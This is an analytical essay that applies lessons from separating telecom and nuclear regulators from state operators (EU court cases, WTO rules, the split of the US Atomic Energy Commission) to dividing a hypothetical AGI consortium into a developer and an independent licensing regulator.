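Closing the laboratory would end its sales, and with them the reason to keep rivals out. A financial conflict of interest could return if fees funded the regulator. A fee for each licence granted would reward the regulator for approving applications, much as critics said lease revenue did offshore. A flat annual charge on the industry would do so less, and Graham and Reilly recommend that the offshore industry pay for its own regulators through fees.

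The equity conflict would end only if the states gave up their stake. If they sold the laboratory's models to a company in return for shares or royalties, they would still have a stake in a licensee and want it to do well.

The reputational conflict of interest would remain almost intact, because the consortium's old models could stay in use for years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that withdrawing one of them would spare the public a net loss of 30 but cause the regulator 60 in embarrassment. With the same weight of 0.6 on the embarrassment, withdrawal scores 30 − 36 = −6, so the model stays in use even though the calculation includes no profit for the laboratory.

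The engineers might become more attached to familiar methods after the laboratory closes. While it was running, they would at least find out when a safety technique stopped working on newer models. As regulators, they could go on requiring the technique for years without trying it themselves.

The regulator would still hold its licensees' secrets but would have no products of its own to use them on. The danger would instead come from people who could use the secrets to help a company, such as officials of a member state with a favoured company, or inspectors who left to work for a licensee. Former laboratory engineers would be especially easy to hire away, and the hope of a job could make them lenient before they left. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in several industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, took a senior post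 with a company she had regulated. They consider capture plausible in such a case but not proved.

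## Separating operator from regulator: the telecommunications record

State telephone monopolies once faced a version of the in-house laboratory problem. In the 1980s every member of the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, had a full or partial state monopoly in telecommunications. A ministry or public corporation ran the network, and it usually also supplied the telephones, wrote the technical rules for equipment and decided which other companies' products customers could plug in. When governments began to let competitors sell telephones, the monopolist was already regulating those competitors' products, because it had the engineers and the technical rules.

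These telephone administrations are a closer match for a converted regulator than the environmental agencies that Konisky and Teodoro studied, which had no business of their own to protect. Some telephone administrations used their power to make rules to protect their own businesses. In 1979 the company Telespeed Services complained about the UK Post Office, which then ran the country's telephones and telex. The complaint led to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 1982* (1982) against the Post Office's successor, British Telecommunications (BT). The Post Office and BT had both used a statutory rule-making power against private agencies that relayed telex messages between foreign countries at cut prices.

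### A cheap telephone in Belgium

The leading case involved GB-Inno-BM, a Belgian retailer whose shops sold cheap telephones from outside the European Community. The Régie des Télégraphes et des Téléphones (RTT), a public body managed by a minister, had a monopoly on the Belgian network and supplied every subscriber's first telephone. Anyone could sell second telephones, including RTT, but customers could connect a rival's model only if RTT had approved it. RTT also wrote the specifications for approval.

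GB's telephones had not been approved, and RTT sued because GB had not told customers that they were barred from connecting them to the network. RTT did not object to the sale itself. GB replied that it did not have to warn customers, because a system in which a seller approved its competitors' products was illegal. The Brussels commercial court asked the European Court of Justice whether GB was right.

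Before the Court decides a case, one of its advocates general may publish an independent opinion, which the judges are free to reject. Darmon (1989), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon*, began with the adage that nobody can be both judge and party, but concluded that Belgium's system was lawful. On the free movement of goods, which he considered first, he reasoned that a state may protect its telephone network from faulty equipment, and that RTT's rules and fees were the same for Belgian and imported telephones. If such rules were acceptable, he could not see why they would restrict imports more merely because a competitor applied them.

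Darmon focused on how RTT used its power. He cited an earlier case in which the French postal authorities had repeatedly refused to approve British franking machines. The Court had condemned the refusals, but not the authorities' power to make them. He therefore proposed one condition, that a rejected trader could challenge the refusal in a court able to examine the reasons, including technical ones, with the help of experts if necessary. Most member states already allowed this, and he thought only Italy, Ireland and Luxembourg would have to change their laws.

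GB and the Commission had also relied on competition law, which forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Darmon rejected this argument too, because holding a dominant position is legal and an abuse requires actual conduct. He conceded that the risk of misuse might be higher when the approver was also a seller. But condemning the power because of that risk would presume misconduct without proof, which he found unacceptable in a liberal legal system.

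The Court gave its judgment in December 1991. It agreed with Darmon about free movement, ruling that a public undertaking may approve equipment it has not supplied only if traders can challenge its decisions in court. The European Court of Justice's *Procureur du Roi v Jean-Marie Lagauche and others* (1993) restates that part of the ruling. The Court disagreed with Darmon about competition law, holding that Belgium could not let RTT set the standards for telephones and check its rivals' compliance while it competed with them.

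RTT had argued, much as Darmon did, that nobody had shown an abuse. The judges answered that the state had extended a monopoly over the network into the market for telephones without any objective justification, and that this was illegal in itself, whether or not RTT had treated anyone unfairly. A seller that wrote the specifications and granted the approvals could decide at will which telephones could connect to the network.

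Darmon's position has some merit, because it leaves the power with the people who know the network best and corrects them when they go wrong. Its weakness is that somebody has to notice the mistake and prove it. A trader can appeal against a refusal, but it is much harder to appeal against a specification that is slightly stricter than necessary, or a test that takes four months instead of two. The Court's rule requires no such proof, but it disqualifies a body that may be entirely honest and is probably the most knowledgeable one available. This was a minor drawback for telephones, since other engineers could learn to test them. The Court has since applied similar reasoning to sports federations that authorise rival events.

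### The directive and the French laboratory

By the time of the judgment, the European Commission had already made independence a general rule. *Commission Directive 88/301/EEC* (1988) required member states to withdraw exclusive rights to import, sell, connect and maintain terminal equipment (telephones, modems, fax machines and anything else attached to the public network). Under Article 6, from 1 July 1989 a body independent of every company selling telecommunications goods or services had to draw up the specifications, monitor their application and grant approvals. According to the preamble, leaving this job to a competitor would create an "obvious conflict of interest".

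The Commission saw that independence would not be enough. Competitors did not know exactly what specifications their products had to meet, how long approval would take, or what it would cost. The directive therefore required states to publish the specifications and procedures in stages over two and a half years. Drafts were due by the end of 1988 for extra telephones and modems, by September 1989 for mobile telephones and telex terminals, and by June 1990 for the subscriber's first telephone. The monopolies had also tied customers into long rental contracts, which would have left newcomers with few buyers, so the directive let customers leave on no more than a year's notice.

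France challenged the directive, and in March 1991 the Court struck down some parts, including the one on rental contracts, but upheld the requirement of independence. It was still unclear what counted as independent, but the Court soon had a chance to clarify this in cases involving French traders facing prosecution for selling unapproved equipment.

A Mrs Taillandier was charged with selling fax machines without approval in April 1990. In May 1989, just before the directive's deadline, France had moved specifications and approvals out of the directorate that ran the telephone network and into a new regulatory directorate. Both directorates belonged to the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. The European Court of Justice's *Criminal proceedings against Annick Neny, née Taillandier* (1993) held that this did not satisfy the directive, because directorates of the same authority are not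 independent of each other.

France had meanwhile gone further with a law of July 1990 that made France Télécom a legal entity separate from the ministry, so the regulator and the operator were now different bodies. But they were still linked, because the only laboratory in France recognised for most of the tests belonged to France Télécom's research centre, and its director was a France Télécom employee. Thierry Tranchant, on trial for advertising unapproved cordless telephones, answering machines and fax machines, argued that this link made the whole approval system invalid.

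The French government argued, reasonably, that the laboratory applied known procedures and recorded the raw results, while the ministry made the decision. The laboratory also met a European standard on the impartiality of testing laboratories. The Commission replied that a laboratory could keep a competitor off the market by prolonging the tests. A company that failed would find the result hard to contest, because no other authorised laboratory in France could repeat the tests.

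In *Affaire C-91/94* (1995), the European Court of Justice agreed with Tranchant. The ministry's check relied essentially on the test results, so testing was an integral part of it. A laboratory attached to a seller of telephones therefore could not be independent. The impartiality standard did not change this, because the law imposing it was meant instead to spare manufacturers repeated tests in several countries.

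The rule is still in force, though narrower. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2008/63/EC* (2008) replaced the 1988 text. Its current version, from March 2026, still requires an independent body to monitor the specifications but no longer mentions granting approvals. Since a 1999 reform, manufacturers have been able to declare most equipment compliant themselves, and the authorities check products already on sale.

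The Lagauche ruling showed a limit to the independence these rules require. The case concerned cordless telephones and walkie-talkies, some of them outside the directive. For the equipment outside it, the judges applied only the Treaty's competition rule and held that it did not prevent a minister from authorising radio equipment as part of a minister's normal powers. The Belgian minister responsible for telephones also managed RTT. A government could therefore own the operator and, in some matters, license its competitors.

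### A clause in the trade rules

In the 1990s the separation of regulator and operator spread well beyond Europe, largely through trade negotiations. Governments that promised at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to open their telephone markets also needed to assure foreign companies of fair treatment. So the governments wrote a short list of regulatory principles, the Reference Paper, which each could add to its own binding commitments.

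Its fifth clause, as given in the WTO's *Negotiating Group on Basic Telecommunications* (1996), requires a regulator that is "separate from, and not accountable to" any supplier of basic telecommunications services. The regulator's decisions and procedures must be impartial towards everyone in the market. The fourth clause requires governments to publish licensing criteria, the time a decision normally takes and the terms of individual licences, and to give rejected applicants reasons on request. Applicants can use the published decision time to challenge delays.

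Of the 69 governments that had made commitments under the agreement, 61 had accepted the Reference Paper in whole or in part, according to a draft report by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency (ITU, 1997). Separate regulators were still fairly new. Only 12 countries had a national telecommunications regulator in 1990, and 101 had one by the end of 2000 (ITU, 2001). The trade agreement cannot explain all of that growth, since European law, privatisation and lenders' advice also encouraged countries to create regulators.

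In 2004 a WTO panel applied these commitments when it ruled for the United States in a complaint against Mexico. Mexican rules had let Telmex, the largest operator, negotiate the price that foreign companies paid to deliver calls to Mexico, and had required its competitors to charge the same. The panel relied on the Reference Paper's principles on competition and interconnection, not on the regulator clause, but Telmex was another incumbent with a power that a regulator might have held.

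The clause requires separation from suppliers but not from governments. The Digital Regulation Platform's *Regulatory independence* notes that the main supplier in almost every country was then a state-owned monopoly. A minister could appoint the regulator and collect the operator's dividends without breaching the wording of the clause, as long as the regulator did not answer to the operator. The ITU described this definition as the barest minimum people agreed on.

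### The ladder of separation

Telecommunications specialists often rank forms of separation from weak to strong. They are mostly describing the separation of an incumbent's network from the part of its business that competes with the companies using that network. Martin Cave's *Six Degrees of Separation* sets out several variants and discusses the British experience with them. The same steps can describe the division between a regulator and a laboratory. The right-hand columns of this table apply them to the consortium, which the telecommunications literature does not propose.

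| Step | What it divides | In the consortium | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Costs and revenues | Separate budgets for licensing and the laboratory | The same managers decide both |
| Departments | Staff and managers, sometimes with a separate board | Licensing officers with their own chief and no access to the laboratory's plans | A common head and a common reputation |
| Legal entities | The organisation itself, under one owner | A regulator and a public developer, both answering to the member states | The owner's interest in the developer |
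| Ownership | The owner | A regulator, and a laboratory that the states have sold or given away | Old loyalties, and governments' fondness for national companies |

Separate accounts show whether one part of a business is subsidising another or charging it less than outsiders pay, but not whether a manager answered a rival's letter late. ERG (2007), an opinion by Europe's national regulators, treats separate accounts as a support for rules against discrimination. It also describes a stronger remedy, functional separation, which Britain and New Zealand had already adopted and which gives the network business its own staff and management inside the same company. ARCEP's *Functional Separation* (2007), a newsletter from the French regulator, explains that a single remedy for all technical and commercial discrimination is tempting because officials otherwise have to investigate it case by case.

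Ownership defines the stricter forms of separation. A document published by FiberCop, an Italian network company, distinguishes legal separation, where the new entity stays in the same group, from structural separation, which leaves no significant common ownership and bars each company from re-entering the other's business. American courts imposed structural separation when they broke up the Bell telephone system in the 1980s, and some satellite organisations later gave up their commercial operations altogether.

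Governments have tended to strengthen separation over time. The OECD's *Restructuring Public Utilities* (2013) found that, as countries gained experience with weaker forms of separation, some industries moved to stronger ones. This suggests that the weaker forms disappointed people, although governments may also find stronger separation easier to introduce once a weaker form is in place.

The European rulings can be described using the same steps. France's two directorates were at the second step, which the Court found insufficient. When France reached the third step but left the testing laboratory with the operator, the Court objected to that arrangement too. It never required the fourth step, private ownership, and the Treaty leaves that choice to each state. A member state could therefore keep full ownership of its telephone company while a body it had created, and whose head it appointed,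 regulated the company's competitors.

### Britain and India

Britain set up its regulator as it opened the market. A 1981 law separated BT from the Post Office and allowed the government to license competitors. The first, Mercury, received its licence in 1982. The Telecommunications Act of 1984 then ended BT's exclusive privilege, required BT to hold a licence, and created the Office of Telecommunications (Oftel) to enforce the licences, which the minister still granted. If Oftel wanted to change a licence and the company refused, a separate competition authority examined the dispute. The government sold just over half of BT in November 1984 and the rest in the 1990s.

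On paper this was close to a model conversion, with a regulator, an appeal and an operator leaving state ownership, but competition came slowly. The government allowed only BT and Mercury to run national fixed networks until 1991, and nearly every competitor needed BT's lines to reach its customers. Oftel's successor, Ofcom, reviewed the industry in 2004 and concluded that companies relying on BT for access had faced twenty years of slow product development, inferior wholesale products, poor order handling and a lack of transparency. No regulator had formally found BT guilty of discrimination during that time. Ofcom decided that separate accounts and a duty not to discriminate were too weak. BT agreed to put its access network into a division named Openreach, which opened in 2006, and in 2017 it agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company within the group.

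India opened its market before it had a regulator. The Department of Telecommunications made policy, issued licences and ran most of the country's telephones. A 1994 policy invited private companies to compete, and for the next three years they had to get their licences from the department and negotiate with it for connection to its network. Parliament created the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) in 1997, but the department kept the power to license. In 1998, in a dispute over state-owned MTNL's plans to start a mobile service, the Delhi High Court held that the government could issue a licence without TRAI's recommendation.

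In 2000, India's Parliament changed the law to require the government to seek TRAI's advice on new licences, though the government could reject it, and to move disputes to a new tribunal. In October of that year, the department's telephone business became a company, BSNL. This legally separated the operator from the licensor about six years after India had invited competitors in, but the government still granted the licences and owned BSNL.

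The two countries differed in wealth and in the reach of their networks, among other things, so the comparison can't show how much the order of events mattered. India's mobile market later grew enormously, which would be surprising if a ministry's conflict of interest were enough to hold a market back. The cases do show where disputes arose. In India, companies and officials fought over who had the authority to decide, and the question went to the courts while the market was already operating. Britain had settled most of that in advance, and its regulators spent twenty years dealing with BT's control of a network its competitors needed.

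### What state ownership did to prices

If governments favour the operators they own, it should show in the prices they let those operators charge competitors. A new telephone company has to pay the incumbent for carrying calls to the incumbent's customers. Regulators set or supervise this interconnection rate, and the higher it is, the more the entrant pays its largest rival.

In *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006), Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman compared these rates from 1997 to 2003 in the 15 countries that then formed the EU. All 15 had to follow the same European rules on separating regulators from operators, but they differed in how much of the incumbent the state still owned and in how well the law protected the regulator from the government. Edwards and Waverman measured this protection with an index of 12 institutional features.

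They found that entrants paid higher rates where the state owned more of the incumbent, and that the regulator's formal independence reduced this bias. One estimate used fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time to remove lasting differences such as geography or legal tradition. Even small differences in the rate mattered to competitors. An entrant whose customers made 100 million minutes of such calls a year would pay €100,000 more if the rate rose by a tenth of a eurocent a minute.

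This is the most direct evidence available on the equity conflict in a converted consortium, because the governments owned one competitor and regulated the others. It also suggests that the third step of the ladder leaves a measurable problem, since ownership still seemed to matter even though all the regulators in the sample were supposed to be separate from the operators.

The benefit of formal independence is less certain. Johannes Bauer also studied the EU's incumbents in *Regulation and State Ownership* (2005) and reached a contrary result on this point. Part of the problem may be that an index of legal features measures what the statute provides rather than how the regulator behaves. A minister can still influence a regulator that has a fixed term and its own budget, and a determined director may resist that influence without either protection.

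Both findings also leave the cause uncertain. A government that believes in competition may sell its shares, strengthen its regulator and push interconnection rates down within the same few years. The share sale and the stronger regulator would then appear to have lowered the rates, even if the government's convictions were the main cause. Fixed effects do not solve this problem, because convictions change when governments do. The 15 countries also did not choose their institutions independently, since the Commission was pressing all of them to reform. Finally, seven years is a short time to observe changes in law. The 15 countries provide only 105 country-years, and in many of those the institutions did not change.

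A government about to sell shares could instead have wanted to keep rates high until the sale so that investors would pay more. On balance, the ownership result is still believable because it fits an obvious incentive and entrants' complaints at the time.

### From telephones to frontier models

The Tranchant ruling is probably the telecommunications precedent that best applies to AGI. If the member states set up a licensing board with no stake in the laboratory, but the board sent every applicant's model to the laboratory for evaluation because nobody else could do the work, they would recreate the French arrangement of the early 1990s. It would be worse for AGI because a telephone test follows a fixed procedure, while an evaluator searching a model for dangerous abilities has to decide how hard to look and when to stop. A tester with a product of its own could therefore influence the result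 without breaking any rule.

Darmon's alternative of leaving the power where it is and letting the courts correct its use looks weaker for AI than it did for telephones. A Belgian judge could ask an engineer to test a rejected telephone, but an expert reviewing the refusal of a frontier model would need access to the model, substantial computing power, and experience that few people would have gained outside the consortium or the applicant. An international consortium also might not be subject to any court.

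The Reference Paper could serve almost unchanged as a draft for the treaty, but its weakness would carry over. If member states held shares in the laboratory, as MacAskill's plan allows, a regulator separate from the laboratory could still answer to the laboratory's shareholders. The European price data are a reason to take this risk seriously, though they don't show how large the bias would be in AI.

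New telephone companies in Britain needed BT's lines, whereas AI companies with their own chips could train models without the consortium's help. This would make a separate regulator more effective than Oftel was. But if the consortium controlled the supply of chips, or if applicants could pass the safety tests only by using methods it had kept secret, they would depend on it much as the telephone companies depended on BT. The states would then have to set terms on which the consortium shared its chips or methods.

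The largest difference is that a wrongly approved frontier model could do irreversible harm. A wrongly approved telephone might interfere with the network or give somebody an electric shock, but the operator could disconnect it. The worst likely result of RTT's double role was that Belgians paid too much for telephones. European law could therefore concentrate on wrongful refusals and accept a less experienced approver in order to get a neutral one.

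An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the choice. Suppose that out of 100 applications, a neutral but inexperienced regulator wrongly approves 2 and wrongly refuses 5, while an expert regulator that competes with the applicants wrongly approves 1 and wrongly refuses 20. Count each wrongful refusal as a loss of 1. If each wrongful approval is a loss of 5, as it might be for telephones, the neutral regulator's mistakes add up to a loss of 15 and the expert's to 25. If each wrongful approval is a loss of 100, the totals are 205 for the neutral regulator and 120 for the expert. The totals are equal when each wrongful approval is a loss of 15.

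This calculation overstates the expert regulator's advantage because it covers only other developers' models. If the regulator also approves one dangerous model of its own that a neutral body would have stopped, its wrongful approvals rise to 2 and its advantage disappears, however harmful such approvals are. The case for tolerating a conflicted expert therefore depends on somebody else reviewing the laboratory's own models.

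Whether to separate the operator from the regulator also depends on how long a neutral regulator would stay inexperienced. Telephone regulators could learn quickly because the specifications were public and engineers at equipment makers, universities and foreign operators already understood them. When a monopoly on frontier AI ended, most people with recent experience training frontier models would work for the consortium, so a separate regulator would have to recruit its first experts from it.

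## Dividing staff, laboratories and knowledge: the US Atomic Energy Commission

After a dispute over a reactor licence in 1956, congressional staff considered whether the United States should have separate agencies to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. They advised against separation for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did both jobs until Congress abolished it in 1974 and divided its staff and facilities between two successors.

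The AEC is the closest national precedent for dividing an AI consortium, because it began as a monopolist and then licensed newcomers while its own laboratories kept working. But it did not sell electricity and wanted its licensees to succeed, so its conflict of interest encouraged leniency. The Belgian telephone authority, by contrast, had a reason to keep rivals out.

### A monopolist that needed applicants

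Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run a virtual government monopoly on nuclear technology, which was used mostly for weapons. A new law ended the monopoly in 1954, as Walker (2000) recounts in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946 - 1999*, which he wrote as official historian of the agency that now regulates US reactors. The law let companies own reactors under licence and gave them access to technical information that had been secret. It required the AEC to encourage this private industry and protect the public from its hazards, while continuing to make weapons.

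Companies hesitated to build reactors, which were expensive and unproven. The AEC offered them subsidies, research in its national laboratories, and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. Some members of Congress wanted the AEC to build power plants itself because private industry was too slow, and their bill narrowly failed. The AEC therefore badly wanted applicants. In 1955 one commissioner warned that unnecessary regulation could kill the technology at birth.

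Nobody had enough experience to write general standards for every part of a reactor, so the AEC judged each design separately and in two stages. An applicant needed "reasonable assurance" of safety to get a construction permit, and could settle the remaining questions before applying for an operating licence. The main drawback was that by the second stage the applicant had already spent most of the money and was harder to refuse. An AI licence that required a second application before release would have the same drawback.

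The 1956 dispute was over a permit of this kind. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the AEC there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its congressional overseers only if they kept it confidential.

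The commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, adding the word "conditional". One said that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before safety requirements had been met, but that waiting might delay a very important programme. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) notes that 2 of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, without releasing radiation. In 1957 Congress required the panel to publish its reports and the AEC to hold public hearings on every reactor application.

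### Separate offices under the same commissioners

In 1961 the AEC separated its regulatory staff from the rest of the agency. A director of regulation took charge of licensing and inspection, and a general manager kept the laboratories and the development programmes. Two years later the regulators moved to a different site. The AEC now had separate departments, the second step on the ladder of separation used for telephone companies. Both men still reported to the same five commissioners, and the office that managed safety research stayed under the general manager.

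The arrangement came under strain when utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers. They bought 4 in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, and the new designs were much larger than any reactor then running. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulators' caseload grew by about 600%, but their staff by only about 50%.

Larger reactors also raised a new safety problem. After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency cooling system has to pump in more water before the fuel melts. Engineers had assumed that if this system failed, the containment building around the reactor would still hold the radioactive material. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core might break through the building. Safety now depended heavily on the emergency system, which engineers had barely tested.

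The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but weak management and a change of design delayed it. The AEC also moved money from this and other safety research to breeder reactor development. Its regulatory staff and the expert panel objected, but the commissioners decided how the money was spent.

In preliminary experiments in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho electrically heated a model reactor core, let its water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The results cast doubt on the calculations engineers relied on to predict that emergency systems would work. They did not show that real systems would fail, because the model core was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and its water channels were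 laid out differently.

The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional overseers, at a time when utilities were demanding faster licences and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971, before its task force on the problem had finished, the AEC published interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce. Some plants would have to run at lower power, at a real cost to the industry. News of the experiments had nonetheless reached the AEC's critics. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the rules vague, and scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts.

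Public hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim ones, so the regulators' first technical judgement had been roughly right, or at least the hearings did not overturn it. The AEC lost credibility mainly through its haste and secrecy. Even after the regulators moved to another building, the same commissioners decided which experiments to fund, what to publish and which reactors to license, so outsiders could not tell whether the AEC's assurances came from evidence or from its hopes for the breeder.

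Walker doesn't think the AEC neglected safety, and notes that its regulators often imposed requirements against the industry's wishes. He calls his conclusions about the years after 1971 preliminary. In October 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the AEC should act as a referee and would no longer fight the industry's political battles, but critics still compared the agency to a fox guarding a henhouse.

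Concern about this conflict was only one of the reasons for dividing the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* says that supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted separate agencies. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon wanted one agency to develop every source of energy and another to concentrate on licensing reactors, presumably faster. The critics wanted stricter regulation. The two sides could agree on the division partly because they expected different results.

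### Who got what

The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the AEC and created the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Ford signed it on 11 October 1974, and both agencies opened 100 days later, on 19 January 1975. About 6,320 employees went to ERDA and 1,970, or 24%, to the NRC. ERDA also took the national laboratories, the weapons programme, the plants that made nuclear materials and, in general, everything else that the Act did not assign to the NRC.

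The safety researchers were harder to place because both agencies needed them. The original bill would have let the regulator use only ERDA's researchers or outside contractors. The Senate Committee on Government Operations objected in its report, also called *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), that this would leave the regulator evaluating other people's research. The committee wanted most of the 54 people in the AEC's reactor safety research office to move to the regulator. The office's staff were managers who commissioned experiments and judged the results, while contractors did the laboratory work, mostly in AEC-owned facilities. The final Act left the White House budget office to choose who would move. The committee expected the whole reorganisation to add only about $4 million a year to government costs.

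The NRC got a research office but no national laboratory. Under the Act, it can do research itself or pay others to do it. Every federal agency must supply the research that the NRC "deems necessary and requests", and the NRC reimburses the cost. ERDA also had to give the NRC's staff information and physical access to its facilities, so that they could gain the expertise they needed for licensing. If they doubted a company's claim about emergency cooling, for example, they could decide what to test, commission an experiment in a government laboratory and judge the result.

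This is a cheap way to get large experiments, and it prevents the developer from refusing one. It does less to prevent delay, because the Act requires agencies to cooperate over priorities but sets no deadline. The laboratories' staff also depended on ERDA for most of their work. The arrangement is easier to defend than France's reliance on France Télécom's laboratory, because ERDA did not compete with the companies applying for licences. That defence would not apply to a public AI developer that sold its own models.

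The Act made the NRC responsible for licensing some of ERDA's facilities, including new demonstration reactors that supplied power to a utility or tested a design for commercial use. Most of ERDA's other research reactors and its weapons work stayed outside the NRC's authority. A similar exemption would be dangerous for AI, because an unreleased research model may be the most capable in existence. The consortium's successor should need a licence for every frontier training run, including those it calls research.

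The division did not immediately change the habits of the people who moved. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission said that the NRC still had "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top". By then, ERDA had become part of the new Department of Energy. Both the department and the NRC survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

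### The charge of over-caution

The accident at Three Mile Island melted about half of a reactor's core without a major release of dangerous radiation. The NRC responded by tightening its requirements and stationing two inspectors at every nuclear plant. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Companies now complained of too much regulation. In 1994, consultants working for several utilities found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant employees they surveyed reported retribution for resisting such demands.

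A regulator without a development mission might plausibly become too cautious, because people blame officials who approve a reactor that later melts down, but few notice when officials refuse a useful power station. An agency that also had to supply the country with energy would have a reason to avoid both losses. President Trump made a similar argument in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and of ignoring the risks of the energy sources that people use instead.

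The history only partly supports this. Licensing had already become slow under the AEC, which did have a development mission. According to Walker, the average construction permit review took about a year in 1965 and over 18 months by 1970. Longstreth and colleagues put the 1970 figure at 37 months. One utility executive called the process a modern Spanish Inquisition. The regulators had too few staff for the number of applications, and a different mission would not have fixed that.

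Orders for new reactors had also slowed before Three Mile Island. When utilities became interested again in the 2000s, the NRC hired about a third more staff, but few of the planned reactors went ahead. Longstreth and colleagues attribute this mostly to recession, cheap gas and a weakened nuclear supply chain, although they also mention costs added by regulation. In 1997, government auditors complained that the NRC was too lenient and tolerated declining performance at some plants.

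The NRC has also corrected some of its excesses without taking on a development mission. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it concentrated on the most serious risks. The agency said it was already moving in that direction, and in 2000 it introduced an inspection system that matched its response to the safety significance of each problem. Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the change.

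Congress and the president have recently gone further. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the NRC to change its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit the safe use of nuclear energy. The new statement, issued in January 2025, includes "enabling" that use. Executive Order 14300 then required the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months and set deadlines for licensing decisions. More than 25 new sets of rules followed, including a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

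One of the finished rules partly reconnects the regulator with the developers by letting companies support a commercial application with test data from reactors built under Energy Department or military demonstration programmes (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The companies must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. A similar rule would also be sensible for AI, because the regulator could use a developer's tests as evidence without treating them as approval.

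Two other changes affect outside scrutiny. The NRC now aims to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year, Newsroom America reported. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) says the agency is also narrowing the work of the expert panel that objected to the Detroit breeder. The panel will concentrate on novel designs and other significant safety questions, so it would still have reviewed the breeder. Longstreth and colleagues recommended a similar change to the panel but warn that too much reform at once could slow the agency down and weaken public confidence in nuclear safety. It is too early to know whether these rules will speed up construction or make accidents more likely.

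Even with its new mission, the NRC, unlike the AEC, builds no reactors and runs no development programme. An AI regulator without its own laboratory could similarly have a duty to consider the benefits lost when it refuses useful models.

### Allotting the consortium's assets

To divide the consortium, the member states could first list the decisions the regulator will have to make and what each one requires. The regulator should own whatever it needs constantly or could not safely borrow from a developer. For the rest, it needs a legal right of access like the NRC's.

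The table applies this method to six assets. Its allocations are inferences from the nuclear case and the consortium proposals. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

| Asset | Who gets it | Reason | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | Regulator | It cannot judge applications without them | They bring the laboratory's habits, and the developer's own testing suffers |
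| Training staff | Mostly the developer, with a small group for the regulator | Most of their work is building, but inspectors need help reading training records | Too few agree to move, or they go easy on former colleagues |
| Computers | Mostly the developer, with enough for routine tests at the regulator | Training needs far more chips than testing | The developer stalls when the regulator needs extra chips |
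| Model weights | Developer, with full access for the regulator's tests | The developer needs them to operate, and every extra copy is another chance of theft | The developer submits one version for testing and uses another |
| Incident records | Regulator, with a copy for the developer | They show inspectors how training goes wrong | Former laboratory staff hide their own mistakes |
| Confidential methods | Safety methods to the regulator, training methods to the developer | Other companies may need the safety methods to meet the standards | Many methods serve both purposes, and sharing them could help a reckless developer |

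The consortium's evaluation staff are its equivalent of the AEC's 54 research managers. If they stayed with the developer, the regulator would have to ask a competitor of its applicants to interpret test results. The developer and the regulator will want the same people, so an outside arbiter should decide who moves, as the White House budget office did for the AEC. Member states that owned shares in the laboratory would not be neutral, since they would profit from leaving the best staff there. Some staff assigned to the regulator might resign, especially if the developer paid more.

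The following example uses invented numbers to show how the states might divide the computers. If the regulator tests ten models a year and each test uses 5,000 chips for 30 days, it needs 1.5 million chip-days a year, or about 4,100 chips in constant use. That is only 2% of the chips in a laboratory with 200,000. But if three applications arrived together, the regulator would need 15,000 chips at once. It could own 5,000 and have first claim on the developer's chips when it needed more. The treaty should set a deadline for providing those chips, unlike the 1974 Act, which set no deadline for providing research.

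The regulator could not repeat a frontier training run with these 5,000 chips. It would have to use much smaller models to study how a safety method behaves during training, and developers could object that the results did not apply to their own. The nine-inch reactor core provoked the same argument. The regulator may therefore need the right to commission an occasional full-scale experiment from the developer and have its own staff watch the run.

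The incident records need protection from both halves of the consortium. The AEC hid the Idaho results while it was promoting the breeder, but a converted regulator might hide a record because its new chief inspector had caused the incident. An independent panel like the one that reviewed reactor applications could catch this if it had access to the full records. It could publish its conclusions without details that would help someone build a dangerous model.

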